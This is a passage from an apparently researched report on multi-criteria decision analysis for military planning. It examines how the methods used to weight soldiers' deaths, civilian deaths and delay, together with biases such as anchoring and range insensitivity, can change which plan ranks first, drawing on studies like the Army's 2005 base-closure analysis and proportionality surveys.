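The three ranking formulas all rank the same plan first, but they give different results on whether a soldier's death is worse than a civilian's, even though the commander gave the same answer each time. This may be acceptable in exchange for a quick interview when the choice is between radars, but when lives are at stake, the choice of formula settles a moral question that nobody put to the commander. There is also some evidence that asking the extra questions improves accuracy. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence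 of response error* added random error to simulated answers and found that weights based on ratios performed better than weights based on rankings under some levels of error.

In pairwise comparison, the decision maker compares two criteria at a time. The best-known form is the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The decision maker says how many times more important one criterion is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. If a commander says that civilian deaths matter twice as much as own deaths, own deaths twice as much as delay, and civilian deaths four times as much as delay, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If he instead says that civilian deaths matter five times as much as delay, his answers contradict each other. AHP averages out the inconsistency and measures its size, and this check is the method's main attraction.

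However, Wall and MacKenzie point out that AHP's pairwise comparisons use only rank and relative importance, whereas swing weighting also uses the range of each criterion. An analyst can fix this by asking about swings, but the standard AHP scale uses whole numbers, so it cannot express this commander's view that saving the civilians was worth 1.25 times as much as saving the soldiers. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 3 for three criteria to 780 for 40.

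With direct trade-off questions, the analyst asks the commander for the exchange rate. The analyst describes two imaginary outcomes with the same delay. In one, no soldiers and 40 civilians die. In the other, 20 soldiers die, along with some number of civilians. The commander says what that number must be for the two outcomes to be equally bad. If he says eight, he is treating the deaths of 20 soldiers as equal to the deaths of 32 civilians, again a rate of 1.6. A second question, about delay and civilian deaths, gives the remaining weight. In a similar method, called pricing out, the commander says how much money each improvement would be worth.

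Trade-off questions rely least on formulas, and they make the commander see what he is giving up. They are also the hardest to answer, and some officers would refuse. The answers also depend on the shape of the value functions, so the analyst has to settle those first. For a decision about lives, it is sensible to get a first set of weights from swing weighting and then test them with a few trade-off questions.

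### The swing weight matrix

Even people who understand swing weighting tend to slip back into judging importance alone. Parnell and Trainor quote an analyst who complained that when you explain variation to people, "they seem to get it, and they forget". Weights from an interview also come without reasons, which is a problem when an auditor or a general later asks for an explanation.

The swing weight matrix addresses both problems. Its columns show how important a criterion is, and its rows show how much the criterion varies across the options. The group places every criterion in a cell before anyone assigns numbers. If one criterion is higher than another on importance or variation, and at least equal on the other dimension, it must get more weight. No rule determines whether a very important criterion that varies little should outweigh a less important one that varies a lot, so the group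 has to judge that.

The group must also define "importance" for each decision, which can be the hardest part. In one intelligence study, a gap was most important if only one kind of intelligence, such as intercepted signals, could fill it. In a study of where to base a growing mission, analysts filled the cells with numbers in advance. During meetings with senior officials, the analyst moved criteria between cells with a mouse as the officials directed, and the results updated on screen. The officials could adjust the numbers, and they preferred this method to a longer interview. But whoever fills in the cells sets the exchange rates between criteria, and the tool could hide those numbers. That seems tolerable when choosing a site, but much less so when the criteria include both soldiers' deaths and civilians' deaths.

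### The 2005 base closures

The US Army's 2005 base-closure analysis is the best-documented military use of the matrix. Congress had made "military value" the primary consideration in deciding which bases to close or reorganise. According to the Department of the Army's *Analysis and Recommendations BRAC 2005* (2005), the Army scored 87 installations and 10 leased sites on 40 criteria, from land for tank manoeuvres to local crime. In the previous round, in 1995, it had ranked different types of base separately and set weights for the government's broad selection criteria first. In 2005, experts weighted the 40 detailed criteria, and the broad weights followed from those.

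Parnell and Trainor recount that three analysts with doctorates spent several hours deciding how to define importance. They settled on how hard it would be for the Army to change a feature of a base. Land for large manoeuvres went in the column for highest importance because the Army could hardly buy more of it, while offices went in the lowest because the Army could build them. The highest cell got 100 points and the lowest 1, and the analysts rounded the scores, mostly to multiples of 5, to avoid false precision. Dividing each score by the total gave manoeuvre land for heavy vehicles a weight of 5.45 percent and classrooms 0.27 percent.

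The team drew up the matrix before it had the data. When the data arrived, it moved some criteria up or down a row because they varied more or less than expected, but it moved none to a different column. Because every criterion needed certified data from every site, the team also used the matrix to reject proposed criteria that would have landed in the lowest cell.

One senior official objected that facilities for urban warfare training had only 10 points, even though such training was critical to the war on terrorism. The analysts replied that the Army could build those facilities at another base, and he accepted the weight. The low weight measured how much the facilities should affect the choice of which bases to keep, so using it in a model for planning training would give a badly wrong answer.

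The scores were only one input to the closure decisions. Fort Bliss came first with 6.25 out of 10, and a leased law school came last with 0.91. A second model then selected the set of bases with the highest total value that still met the Army's needs, such as keeping at least 99 percent of its heavy manoeuvre land. Analysts added constraints for sites with unique functions, which kept Tripler, the Army's only medical centre in the Pacific, in the set although it ranked 87th. Senior leaders then used their own judgement to retain 13 sites that the model had left out. The Army also decided that it could close some sites that the model had kept, including Hawthorne Army Depot, which ranked 31st.

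On average, the bases marked for closure ranked 70th out of 97. *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)* (Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell, 2006) reports that the independent commission reviewing the proposals accepted 95 percent of the Army's recommendations, and that the Army expected to save $1.5 billion a year. For the Pentagon as a whole, *Military Bases* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found "varying success" in cutting surplus infrastructure, modernising the forces and getting the services to share bases. The Army used its military value model again to choose which combat brigades to disband, according to GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2013), but the auditors wanted improvements in how it decided where to station units.

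The case is good evidence that an army can produce explicit weights, defend them to auditors and act on them, but weaker evidence that the weights were right. The recommendations that the commission accepted reflected capacity limits, costs and the leaders' own judgement as well as the weights. The Department of the Army reported that its proposals raised overall military value by 11 percent, but it measured that gain with the same model it had used to help choose the closures.

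The conditions were also far easier than in war. The Army's senior review group had 13 months to notice mistakes between first approving the weights in February 2004 and approving the final results in March 2005, while a commander at the bridge may have a few hours.

### When adding up is legitimate

An additive model is valid only if the person's preferences have a certain structure, which the analyst should test before asking for weights. The main condition is preference independence, which means that how someone trades off two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. For example, the analyst might ask whether the commander would rather lose 5 soldiers and 30 civilians or 12 soldiers and 5 civilians if the brigade takes the bridge at once, then ask the same question for a bridge taken 48 hours late. For the condition to hold, the commander must give the same answer both times.

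How a commander trades one outcome against another may depend on a third. He might believe that soldiers should accept extra risk to spare civilians while they are fighting for something useful, but that he has no right to sacrifice 12 of them for a bridge that no longer matters. His sense of fairness can have a similar effect. If he has lost no soldiers, he may feel obliged to wait several hours to save a few civilians, but after losing 15, he may feel that his brigade has already carried its share of the danger. Both attitudes are coherent, but an additive model can't represent either of them, whatever the weights, because it assumes that the trade-off between two outcomes stays the same when a third changes.

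The analyst can sometimes repair the model by merging the criteria that interact. Ewing and colleagues list a method for building scales for interdependent criteria as one contribution of the base-closure work. For the bridge, the staff could combine own deaths and delay into one scale and ask the commander to value "12 deaths, on time" and "12 deaths, too late" as separate outcomes. This works for a few combinations, but the number of questions soon becomes unmanageable.

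The value functions must also have the right shape. It is not enough for them to put outcomes in the right order, because the model adds and compares differences in value. If the commander regards the step from 0 to 10 deaths as just as bad as the step from 10 to 20, the function has to fall by the same amount over both. Wall and MacKenzie find the shape by cutting the range into equal pieces and asking the decision maker to rate each piece from 0 to 10. For the radar's range, the ratings drop from 10 for the first 100 kilometres to 0.05 for the tenth. Dividing each rating by their sum, 44.65, and adding them up gives points on a curve, to which they fit the function

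$$v(x)=\frac{1-e^{-a(x-x_{\min})}}{1-e^{-a(x_{\max}-x_{\min})}}$$

where *x* is the radar's range in kilometres and *a*, here 0.0033, controls how quickly the curve flattens.

The same procedure can give a surprising result when the criterion is deaths. Suppose the commander thinks each further ten civilian deaths are worse than the ten before, and rates the four pieces of the range 1, 2, 3 and 4. His weights stay the same. Plan A, with the most civilian deaths, now ranks first with 0.667, ahead of C with 0.658 and B with 0.654, even though the new ratings seem to take a harsher view of mass killing. This happens because 40 percent of the weight on civilian deaths now falls on the 31st to the 40th, which none of the plans would cause. The exchange rate is also no longer a single number. A soldier's death counts as four civilian deaths among the first ten and as one among the last ten, so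 the analyst has to check the rate at several points.

The harm from delay can follow yet another pattern. If enemy reinforcements will reach the bridge after 30 hours, a 24-hour delay may do no harm, but a 48-hour delay may make the mission fail. Counting the first 30 hours as harmless would raise plan B's score from 0.623 to 0.748 and leave the other two plans' scores unchanged.

Wall and MacKenzie also offer a shortcut that would be risky for deaths. The analyst asks for a level that is too bad and a level that is good enough, then draws a straight line between them. For the weight of a soldier's radio, 20 kilograms is too much and 8 is good enough, so anything lighter than 8 gets the full score. If a staff did the same for civilian deaths and called five good enough, the model would treat five deaths as no worse than none. A commander looking at the weights would not see this threshold,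 because it is in the value function.

### Value functions and utility functions

The functions so far are all value functions. To find a utility function, which also reflects attitude to risk, the analyst has to ask about gambles. For example, the analyst might ask the commander how many civilian deaths, if certain, would be as bad as an even chance of 0 or 40. Someone indifferent to risk would say 20, the average. If the commander says 26, he would accept six extra expected deaths to be sure of avoiding the worst case.

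Since that gamble is halfway between best and worst, 26 deaths get a utility of 0.5, compared with a value of only 0.35 on the straight-line value function. The difference matters for plan B, whose five expected civilian deaths might mean either five almost certain deaths or a seven-in-eight chance that nobody dies and a one-in-eight chance that a shell hits a full shelter and kills 40. If the staff enters the expected number of deaths, the value model scores both at 0.875 on that criterion. The utility function, with straight lines drawn between the commander's three known points, rates the certain deaths higher, at about 0.90 against 0.875 for the gamble.

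Adding up utilities requires a stricter condition than adding up values. The commander must not care whether bad outcomes occur together. For example, a commander might have to choose between two coin tosses. In the first, 20 soldiers and 40 civilians die on heads, and nobody dies on tails. In the second, the soldiers die on heads and the civilians die on tails. Each group has a 50% chance of dying in either toss, so an additive utility model scores the two equally. But a commander who most wants to avoid losing all 60 people would choose the second, while one who wants some chance that everybody survives would choose the first.

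## What happens when officers are asked for numbers?

Officers can give numerical weights, and each officer tends to be consistent about which criterion matters most. They are much less consistent, with themselves or with one another, about how much more it matters than the others. The evidence comes from a Finnish experiment on air combat, a US Army study of route planning and several surveys about harm to civilians. All of it concerns imagined or simulated operations, and neither of the studies that report weights included civilian deaths as a criterion.

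### Two commanders and five methods

A commander's written intent passes through several levels of staff, and each level can misread it. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, cite a 1997 study in which company commanders failed to follow their battalion commander's intent. To remedy this, they propose sending numerical weights down the chain with the written statement.

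Two Finnish Air Force officers whose duties include commanding air operations each took charge of two imaginary operations, in which 16 fighters had to protect a ground target from a larger enemy force. The criteria were the numbers of own aircraft lost, enemy aircraft destroyed and missiles fired. Both officers weighted these criteria using five of the methods described in the previous section.

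| Method | A, operation 1 | A, operation 2 | B, operation 1 | B, operation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMARTER | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 |
| Direct rating | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Swing weighting | 0.47, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.16, 0.31 | 0.44, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.23, 0.32 |
| SMART | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 | 0.63, 0.05, 0.32 | 0.79, 0.05, 0.16 | 0.77, 0.04, 0.19 |
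| AHP | 0.78, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.72, 0.05, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.71, 0.10, 0.19 |

*Each cell gives the weights on own survival, enemy losses and saving missiles, in that order.*

Survival had the largest weight in all 20 sets. Within each operation, each commander also ranked the three criteria in the same order with every method. The sizes of the weights varied much more. In the first operation, Commander A's weight on survival ranged from 0.47 with swing weighting to 0.78 with AHP. It was 1.6 times his weight on enemy losses with swing weighting and 5.6 times with AHP. For Commander B, that ratio ranged from 1.7 with swing weighting to almost 16 with SMART, though Virtanen and colleagues suspect that he made a mistake in using SMART and AHP.

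Some of the apparent agreement comes from the formulas. SMARTER uses only the ranking, and the two commanders ranked the values for the second operation the same way, so their SMARTER weights are identical. When they chose their own numbers by direct rating, Commander A gave survival 0.65 and Commander B gave it 0.50.

The commanders found SMARTER the easiest method but knew it conveyed the least about their priorities. They thought direct rating and swing weighting expressed their preferences best, and they considered AHP impractical. Direct rating doesn't mention ranges, yet it gave weights fairly close to those from swing weighting. Virtanen and colleagues suggest that the commanders already knew the ranges and allowed for them without being prompted. Commanders might not do that with a less familiar criterion, such as expected civilian deaths in a city they have never seen.

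Commander A also changed his priorities between operations. In the first he ranked destroying enemy aircraft above saving missiles, and in the second he reversed them. His weights therefore depended on the operation as well as on him, and a decision aid that reused his weights from the first operation would have misrepresented his priorities in the second.

### Did the weights help the staffs?

The researchers gave one group of staff officers only the commander's written intent. Others also got his weights and a computer model containing 2,041 candidate plans. The plans differed in how close the fighters could come to the enemy, the range at which they fired and the spacing between formations. Five air-warfare experts had helped rank every plan on each criterion.

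Experienced controllers and flight leaders then carried out the chosen plans in a simulator, against an enemy with 1.5 times as many aircraft. The commanders watched recordings of the results without knowing how the staff had produced each plan. They rated whether each operation had followed their intent, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (full agreement).

| Commander, operation | Without weights: enemy lost, own lost, missiles | Rating | With weights: enemy lost, own lost, missiles | Rating |
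|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 8, 2, 13 | 2 | 24, 1, 28 | 4 |
| A, 2 | 24, 3, 36 | 2 | 12, 0, 18 | 4 |
| B, 1 | 21, 2, 38 | 3 | 12, 0, 18 | 5 |
| B, 2 | 7, 1, 18 | 2 | 12, 0, 18 | 5 |

All eight runs protected the target, and the plans made with weights destroyed 60 enemy aircraft in total, the same number as those made without weights. The plans made with weights lost one friendly aircraft and used 82 missiles, while those made without weights lost eight and used 105.

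The results for Commander A suggest that his priorities reached the staff. When he put enemy losses above saving missiles, the plan made with his weights used more missiles than the standard plan and destroyed three times as many aircraft. When he reversed that order, his plan used half as many missiles as the standard plan and destroyed half as many aircraft.

Every method ranked enemy losses last among Commander B's criteria, but he said he had judged the runs by enemy losses and his own side's survival. His ratings fit his weights better than his explanation does. In the first operation, he gave a 5 to the run that destroyed 12 aircraft and lost none, and only a 3 to the run that destroyed 21 and lost two.

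The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the weights. The officers who had the weights also had the experts' rankings of 2,041 plans, and no group had the model without the weights. Different officers used the two procedures, so one group may have been better at planning. The commanders saw the losses before giving their ratings, and a commander who cares most about survival will probably like a run in which all his aircraft return, even if the staff misunderstood him. Three of the four runs planned with weights had identical results, which suggests that the staffs chose much the same plan each time. If so, the experiment contains fewer independent tests than the table implies.

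Virtanen and colleagues call the study exploratory. It had two commanders, one kind of operation and an enemy that followed scripted rules, and its model left out geography.

The weights also don't show how many missiles a commander would use to save an aircraft. The model scored each plan by its place in the experts' ranking, so a weight of 0.47 on survival is the value of moving from the worst-ranked plan to the best-ranked one, however many aircraft that saves. If a commander was thinking of lost aircraft when he gave the weight, it meant something slightly different to him than it did in the model.

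### Twenty American soldiers choose a route

An older US study shows how far people in one army can differ. Klimack (2002), in *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions*, interviewed 20 US Army soldiers, 12 of them officers, at Fort Jackson in South Carolina. Klimack, an Army colonel, asked each to imagine leading a unit on a drive of about 600 miles to an assembly area nearer the front. They had to weigh four criteria:

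- miles of road within range of enemy artillery, from 0 to 500
- places where the enemy could set an ambush, from 0 to 50
- fuel left on arrival, from 0 to 100 percent
- travel time, from 12 to 24 hours.

The first two concern force protection, and the others concern logistics. Nineteen of the 20 soldiers gave force protection at least half of the total weight. The exception was a junior enlisted soldier, who gave it 0.16 and gave travel time 0.62. The officers gave force protection between 0.50 and 0.83.

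They disagreed much more about which danger was worse. Ten gave more weight to ambushes, seven to artillery, and three weighted them equally. Among the officers alone, the weight on ambushes ranged from 0.06 to 0.56.

Two captains show what such a gap means. One gave ambushes 0.56 and artillery 0.19, and the other gave them 0.06 and 0.61. Averaged over the full ranges, the first captain would drive about 29 extra miles within range of enemy guns to avoid one ambush site:

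$$\frac{0.56/50}{0.19/500}\approx 29$$

The second captain would drive about one mile. Both captains put force protection well ahead of logistics, so a survey that asked only which mattered more would have recorded them as agreeing.

The difference is large enough to change the decision. On the most likely figures for Klimack's six routes, the first captain's answers favour a route with five ambush sites and 499 miles under enemy guns, while the second captain's favour one with 30 ambush sites and only one such mile. Any program that chose a single route for both captains would have to send at least one of them along a route that scores badly on that captain's own priorities.

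Every soldier saw the same ranges, so differences in range cannot explain this variation. Some of it may reflect different beliefs about how dangerous an ambush site is. The criteria counted miles and sites rather than deaths, so a soldier who expected most of the sites to be empty could reasonably give the number of sites little weight. The weights therefore mix soldiers' value judgements with their own forecasts of danger, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

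Klimack was mainly interested in attitudes to risk. He obtained a value function from each soldier for each criterion, and then a utility function in two ways. In one, he used the kind of question about gambles described in the previous section. In the other, he asked what odds would make a gamble as good as a guaranteed result. When he allowed for uncertainty about road conditions, the value model and the averaged utility model gave different best routes for six of the 20 soldiers. The two ways of asking about gambles gave different best routes for only one. For these soldiers, including attitudes to risk therefore mattered more than the method used to measure them.

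The soldiers' answers showed risk aversion in only about half of the cases. In another 40 percent, the same person was cautious over one part of a criterion's range and willing to take risks over another. Klimack concludes that the common assumption of risk aversion fits this group poorly, and perhaps military operations generally. A developer who builds risk aversion into a planning tool by default would misrepresent many of these soldiers.

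Each person took 60 to 90 minutes to answer the questions for four criteria. The two utility functions agreed better when the questions about values came between the two sets of utility questions, which Klimack found counterintuitive.

Neither he nor the Finnish researchers asked anyone to weigh civilian deaths. Another data set that Klimack used comes closer. It is from a 1998 study of information operations, which aim to disrupt an enemy's information and communications. In that study, an Air Force captain named Doyle listed the drawbacks to consider, including risk to friendly personnel and collateral damage. Doyle obtained value and utility functions from professionals in the field for a tool to help staffs choose between courses of action. Military analysts have therefore put both kinds of harm into one model before, although for operations that seldom involve bombing.

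### How many civilian deaths are acceptable?

The law of proportionality requires officers to compare civilian harm with military advantage. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether officers agree on how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. According to *Study Reveals*, published by the Israel Democracy Institute, where Sulitzeanu-Kenan is a researcher, the team surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

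The officers and academics understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers changed with the facts that ought to matter. The ordinary citizens did worse at this. But neither the officers nor the academics came reasonably close to agreeing on an answer. Statman and colleagues conclude that the principle may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to follow it.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a related experiment, also found that judgements of proportionality vary with relevant facts. Its 331 participants, lawyers and legal academics, assessed targeted killings of suspected terrorists.

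Officers can respond to facts in the same way and still give very different numbers. In an invented example, one officer would accept 4 civilian deaths to destroy an ordinary command post and 8 to destroy the enemy's main headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 40. Both double their number for the more valuable target, but the second officer would accept five times as many deaths as the first in either strike.

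Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing quantity as a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", he told the institute. The researchers had hoped the experts would help them find it.

A survey that records only the acceptable number of deaths doesn't show why officers disagree. In the invented example, the second officer may care one fifth as much about civilians as the first, or may think that destroying the headquarters would do five times as much to win the war, a judgment that is partly a forecast. A developer therefore should not convert the survey's answers directly into weights on civilian life.

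The answers also differed widely between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Statman, who helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code, said that Israeli officers were "far less tolerant" than their international counterparts. But the only officers surveyed were Israeli and American, so the results don't show how Israeli officers compare with those of other countries.

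The survey also took place years before the war in Gaza. The looser thresholds reported from that war are a reason to doubt that weights collected in peacetime would still describe an army's priorities after a massacre of its own civilians. They don't refute the survey, which asked individual officers about hypothetical cases.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's programme on national security, would instead judge an army by its procedures, including how it decided to attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. That is sensible advice for a military court, but it does not help someone building a tool that scores plans, because the tool cannot produce a score until somebody supplies the number.

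### Protecting soldiers at civilians' expense

The surveys of proportionality leave out the attacker's own losses, but an Israeli study by Kimhi and Kasher (2015), *Moral Dilemmas in Military Situations*, includes them. It gave 122 regular infantry soldiers, 120 reservists and 112 students a scenario about a night raid on a house where a wanted terrorist is hiding. Someone opens heavy fire from the house, and women and children are waving from the windows. The danger to the unit grows the longer it stays.

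The participants imagined commanding the unit and rated possible orders from 1, "certainly not", to 5, "certainly yes". Some orders, such as firing anti-tank missiles or bulldozing the house with everyone inside, used heavy force. Others, such as holding fire or trying to negotiate, put the soldiers at more risk. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, with higher numbers meaning more force.

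The average was 3.07, close to the middle of the scale. Regular soldiers averaged 3.20, reservists 3.01 and students 2.98, and the group they belonged to explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Politics and religion mattered more. Participants who were more right-wing or more religious chose more force, with correlations of about 0.4 for each. The best predictor was how strongly participants accepted the principle that soldiers should balance military gain against harm to civilians. Those who accepted it more chose less force, with a correlation of about 0.6.

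Kimhi and Kasher write that a commander's professional judgement of proportionality ideally should not correlate with politics or religion. Their data cannot show whether training achieves this, because only about 7 percent of the participants were officers. The study also used a convenience sample. Psychology students gave questionnaires to soldiers they knew, and the student participants answered an online notice. If the same pattern held among commanders, the weights in a decision aid would depend on the political views of the commanders the analyst happened to question.

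The score shows which way someone leans, but not the rate at which they would trade one risk for another. A participant who scores 4 accepts more risk to the family in the house than one who scores 2, but the researchers did not ask how many civilians either would endanger to save one soldier. Participants with different priorities might also give the same order. One might call for a helicopter to protect the unit, and another to stop the terrorist from escaping.

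### When is agreement on order enough?

Officers who rank their priorities in the same order may still need different plans. Suppose a group of commanders considering the attack on the bridge from the previous section all agree that, over the ranges used there, civilian deaths matter most, deaths on their own side come second and delay comes third. Their weights can still lie anywhere in the triangle used to derive SMARTER. The table shows how the three plans score at the triangle's corners.

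| Weights on civilian deaths, own deaths, delay | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | **0.88** | 0.70 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | **0.80** |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | **0.67** | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Each of the three plans comes out best once, so commanders who agreed completely on the order of priorities could still choose an immediate attack behind heavy artillery, a delayed attack with little artillery or a two-day siege. A decision aid given only that order would have no basis for recommending any of the three.

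Sometimes the order of the weights is enough to choose a plan. An additive score changes in a straight line as the weights change, so a plan that scores highest at all three corners also scores highest for every set of weights between them. Staffs can check this in seconds, before asking anyone for a precise number. In the Finnish experiment, Commander B's five sets of weights for the second operation put between 0.45 and 0.77 on survival, but all five led to the same best plan, in which every flight fired its missiles from long range. The same five plans also filled the top five places each time, although their order varied.

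Agreement on direction helps even less with choosing weights. If officers agree that more civilian deaths make a plan worse, every additive model with a positive weight on those deaths fits that judgment, including one that values a civilian's life at a thousandth of a soldier's. Testing for direction can catch a programming error, such as a reversed sign, but it cannot show whether a weight is reasonable.

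For the bridge, the staff would have to ask the commander in charge how much weight he gives to each hour of delay and each soldier's life in this operation. The Finnish results suggest the staff should ask in more than one way and check whether the best plan depends on how they ask before they rely on his answer.

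## Which biases distort the weights people give?

People give different weights when an analyst rewords the questions, starts the scale from another number or divides the criteria more finely, even if their priorities stay the same. Most experiments on these effects asked students or online volunteers to choose flats, cars, jobs or ways to travel. None of the experiments below asked officers to weigh civilian harm in an operation, so the military consequences here are calculated from the three invented plans for capturing the bridge.

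### Ignoring the range

When the range of a criterion grows, its weight should grow too, but people tend to leave it roughly unchanged. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978), a Pentagon-funded study, tested this on psychology undergraduates. In the simpler of its two experiments, students compared three cars on fuel economy and heaviness. The experimenter had given fuel economy a weight of 0.67, over a range of 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The students then had to imagine that every car's mileage had doubled, which made the range 20 to 60 and should have raised the weight to 0.8. One group of 34 had to say whether the weight should change; 24 said no, and only five gave the right answer.

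The researchers suspected that the word "importance" distorted the weights. People treat a criterion's importance as fairly stable, and they may judge it against a range that experience makes plausible, whatever range the analyst shows them. A commander asked about civilian deaths might likewise answer with his last campaign in mind.

Later experiments measured the shortfall with an index that is 0 if people ignore a change of range and 1 if they adjust their weights fully. Subjects averaged 0.34 in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), according to a review of this literature, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009). *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods, and its results suggest that swing weighting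 removes much of the error, but not all of it. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions.

In the bridge example, the commander's swing weights put plan B narrowly ahead. Suppose a staff officer widens the range for civilian deaths from 0–40 to 0–80, perhaps to include a fourth plan, but keeps the old weights. The third row of the table shows the result.

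| Weights on delay, own deaths, civilian deaths | Civilian range | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Civilian deaths per soldier's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 (the commander's) | 0–40 | 0.604 | **0.623** | 0.592 | 1.6 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (equal) | 0–40 | **0.667** | 0.592 | 0.533 | 2.0 |
| 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 (unchanged) | 0–80 | **0.760** | 0.649 | 0.654 | 3.2 |
| 0.18, 0.24, 0.59 (rescored) | 0–80 | 0.721 | **0.734** | 0.712 | 1.6 |

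Plan A, the immediate attack behind heavy artillery, moves into first place and plan B drops to last. The weights now imply that one soldier's death counts as much as 3.2 civilian deaths, double the earlier 1.6. Scoring the wider swing at 200 points instead of 100 restores plan B's earlier rank, as the last row shows.

A partial correction may not return Plan B to first place, because the commander would have to give the wider swing at least 186 points. If he made 62 percent of the full correction, he would give it 162 points, and if he made 78 percent, he would give it 178. Plan A would come first in both cases.

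Range errors often matter less than this. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's fuller experiment, 20 students weighted six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a gas plant, then weighted them again after one range had changed. Only one of the 40 revised weights was right, but the error changed the best option in only three cases. The weights should have changed only slightly, typically by less than 20 percent. The bridge decision has only three criteria, a range that doubles and three plans with similar scores, so a range error is much more likely to change the best option there.

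### Starting numbers and even weights

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, which is 100 in swing weighting and 10 in SMART. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes how the same person might score four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 with SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 with swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top criterion gets half the total weight with SMART and 29 percent with swing weighting. Pöyhönen attributes this to people using the numbers mostly to express a ranking, while the model treats them as exact ratios.

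Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, measured the effect on 146 university students in Tehran. The students weighted cost, time, environment and comfort for a choice between the metro, a taxi and two kinds of bus. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important criteria with both methods, the average weight of the top criterion was 0.420 with SMART and 0.362 with swing weighting. The average weight of the bottom criterion was 0.068 with SMART and 0.128 with swing weighting. The two Finnish air commanders in the previous section followed the same pattern, each giving survival a smaller weight with swing weighting than with SMART in both operations.

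Equalising bias, the tendency to give different criteria similar weights, distorts weights in the same direction as a high starting number. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021), a companion paper from the same experiment, found more of this bias in swing weighting, SMART and point allocation (sharing out points among the criteria) than in AHP or the best-worst method. In the best-worst method, people use a scale from 1 to 9 to compare the most important criterion with each of the others, and then each of the others with the least important.

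It is harder to say which method comes closest to what people really want, because nobody knows the students' true weights. The anchoring study favours the best-worst method because that method spreads the weights furthest, with an average of 0.555 on the top criterion. It argues that SMART and swing weighting both squeeze the weights together, so a wider spread should be nearer the truth. But a scale that runs up to 9 could also stretch the weights too far, and Rezaei devised the best-worst method himself. The study is much better evidence that the choice of method changes the weights than that any one method is right.

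Fully equal weights put plan A first at the bridge, as the second row of the table shows, but A overtakes B once the commander's answers drift just over one fifth of the way from his real weights towards equal ones. The weight on civilian deaths then falls only from 0.42 to 0.40, and the weight on delay rises from 0.25 to 0.27. The starting number alone could cause a shift of that size. Suppose a commander ranks civilian deaths first, own deaths second and delay third, and scores them in steps of 10. In a swing interview he might start at 100 for civilian deaths and go down to 90 and 80, which favours plan A. With SMART he might start at 10 for delay and go up to 20 and 30, which favours plan B.

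### Dividing a criterion into parts

A criterion usually gets more total weight if the analyst splits it into several. The best-known early experiment on this splitting bias is in Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt's *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988). One explanation, given in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is again anchoring. People start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little, so a criterion split into four starts with four shares.

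Pöyhönen reports a case in which splitting objectives into parts changed their average weights. When people weighted two broad objectives directly, each got about half the total on average. When they weighted the parts separately, the objective with four parts got 0.64 and the one with two parts got 0.36. But people differed widely. One person in the same group gave the four-part objective almost the same weight both ways, 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts. For others, splitting an objective lowered its weight. An analyst therefore can't correct one commander's answers by subtracting the average bias of a group.

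The person who drafts the list of criteria could influence which plan comes first without changing any scores. Suppose the staff replaces delay with two criteria, the hours until the first vehicles cross the bridge and the hours until the whole brigade is over, and each plan does equally well on both. If the commander gives the two a total of 70 points, where he gave delay 60, plan A comes first. If the staff instead splits own deaths into infantry deaths and engineer deaths, and the commander gives the two a total of 110 points, where he gave own deaths 80, plan C comes first.

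SMARTER has this problem even when the person is perfectly consistent, because its formula uses only the number of criteria and their order. A delay criterion ranked last of three gets a weight of 0.11. If delay is split into two criteria ranked third and fourth, they get weights of 0.15 and 0.06, which together are nearly twice as much.

### The choice of method and the order of questions

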